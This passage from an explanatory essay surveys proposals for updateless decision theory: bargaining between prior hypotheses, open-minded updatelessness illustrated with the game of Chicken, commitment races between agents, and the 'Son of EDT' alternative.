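With nosy neighbours, a UDT agent always makes rainbows, even after learning that people value puppies. To fix this, Demski has the puppy and rainbow hypotheses bargain, with the updateful policy as the fallback if they can't agree. That fallback guarantees the puppy hypothesis 90, so the agent can't ignore puppies altogether. The policy they agree on still maximises expected utility under some prior, which Demski calls "fair", as opposed to the "honest" prior that reflects what the agent believes.

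A reader objected that if people care about both worlds equally, making only rainbows is correct, because rainbows are easier to make. Demski answered that the equal probabilities represent ignorance of what people value, and that if they value puppies, a universe of rainbows is a disaster the machine could have avoided. Someone who takes expected utility as the final standard has no reason to accept this answer, because the expected utility calculation already counts that disaster, weighted by its probability.

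The method also depends on how someone divides the prior into hypotheses. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under the tails hypothesis. That loss rules out the deal, so the agent refuses. If there is instead a single hypothesis that Omega is tossing a fair coin, the agent pays. Whoever divides the prior therefore decides what the agent will be updateless about. Demski points out another weakness. If whatever is better under one hypothesis is worse under another, no change can benefit both, and the rule can't identify improvements for any other hypothesis.

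### Possibilities that the prior left out

A prior can also fail by leaving something out. *Embedded Agency* noted that a real agent may meet a situation it never considered. *UDT1.01* calls an observation "unplanned" if the agent couldn't or didn't write a policy entry for it.

Macé, Clifton and Kollin use the game of Chicken in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), the proposal from which Demski took the name. Two players head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Alice's opponent moves first, but he can predict her policy perfectly. He dares if he expects her to swerve in response, but swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does. Alice's best policy is therefore always to dare.

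Alice hasn't thought of a "crazy" opponent who dares whatever she does. Her payoffs against the two types are:

| Alice's policy | Normal opponent | Crazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 | −1 |

If the opponent is crazy with probability p, always daring is worth −10p and swerving is worth −1, so Alice should swerve if p is more than 1/10. But her prior leaves out the crazy opponent entirely, rather than giving him a low probability.

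Now Alice's opponent dares, and it occurs to her for the first time that he might be crazy. A closed-minded updateless agent sticks to its policy and crashes if he is crazy. An open-minded one asks what probability it should have given this possibility at the start, then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. If Alice decides the probability should have been 1/2, she swerves.

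She asks only what a better-informed version of her original prior would have contained. This isn't ordinary updating, because she doesn't count his daring as evidence that he is crazy. But outside data has still led her to change the standard she uses to choose.

A normal opponent can take advantage of this. He knows that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow can't always follow the best policy under its revised prior and also avoid this kind of exploitation. They prefer to accept the exploitation. That seems sensible here, because Alice can avoid it only by risking a crash that she now considers quite likely.

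They leave open how Alice should set the new probability. One popular rule is to keep the ratios between the probabilities of the old possibilities the same. If she thought one type of opponent was three times as likely as another, she should still think so after she thinks of a third. Critics reply that discovering a new possibility can be a reason to change those ratios.

### Choosing how much to forget

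These proposals all let the agent revise its standard of choice using only some of its information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that no rule for choosing which information to use is right for every agent. Letting your actions depend on a fact helps you respond to it, but others may exploit that dependence. In the game of Chicken, for example, if you plan to dare only when the other player swerves, a player who knows this can dare and make you swerve.

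Each player therefore has a reason to commit early. Suppose that winning is worth 10, backing down is worth 0 and a crash is worth −50, and that each player's prior gives the other a 90% chance of backing down. Committing to dare then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. If both commit, they crash because both priors were wrong, even though each player chose well by its own prior.

Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a refusal to learn. He wrote that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because learning means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed and said he had exaggerated when he described such agents as scared of information. His concern was whether their actions should depend on what they learn.

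Yudkowsky is right that information can't harm an agent whose policy already gives the best response to it, but that response is best only according to the agent's prior. Two agents with different priors can both respond as their past selves would have wanted and still crash. Soto said he had seen no convincing argument that highly intelligent agents would end up with priors that let them coordinate.

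One idea from the forum is to treat the amount of information to set aside as a decision in itself. You imagine a version of yourself that has forgotten certain facts, and then do what it would have chosen for you. In counterfactual mugging, the result depends on which version you follow:

| Version of you | What it knows | What it tells you to do |
|---|---|---|
| Present | You are on Earth and the coin landed tails | Refuse |
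| Just before the toss | You are on Earth and the coin is fair | Pay |
| Before you knew which world you were in | Lizard World has probability 1/2 and offers more than $4,950 | Refuse |

The version of you just before the toss gives the answer most supporters of UDT want. It doesn't know how the coin landed, but it still knows about the Earth. However, the idea only makes the choice of prior explicit, and you still need some basis for choosing that version over the others. If you decide using everything you know now, you will prefer the version that keeps your $100, and if you decide from complete ignorance, the problem with the lizards returns.

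*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* proposes giving up the search for a privileged prior. It objects that an updateless agent may follow a bad strategy forever because it was once wrong about the world, or even about mathematics. It prefers an agent that starts with evidential decision theory and commits itself to policies over time, using everything it knows at each point. The forum calls the result "Son of EDT".

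This agent will take only the closed box in Newcomb's problem if it anticipated problems of that kind. It will pay Omega if it had already adopted a general policy of paying in such games, but not if it first considers the idea after the coin has landed. Like UDT, it can also go wrong by making permanent commitments when it knows almost nothing. This may happen if it can rewrite itself from the moment it starts running, so its builder might have to keep it from modifying itself until it has learned more.
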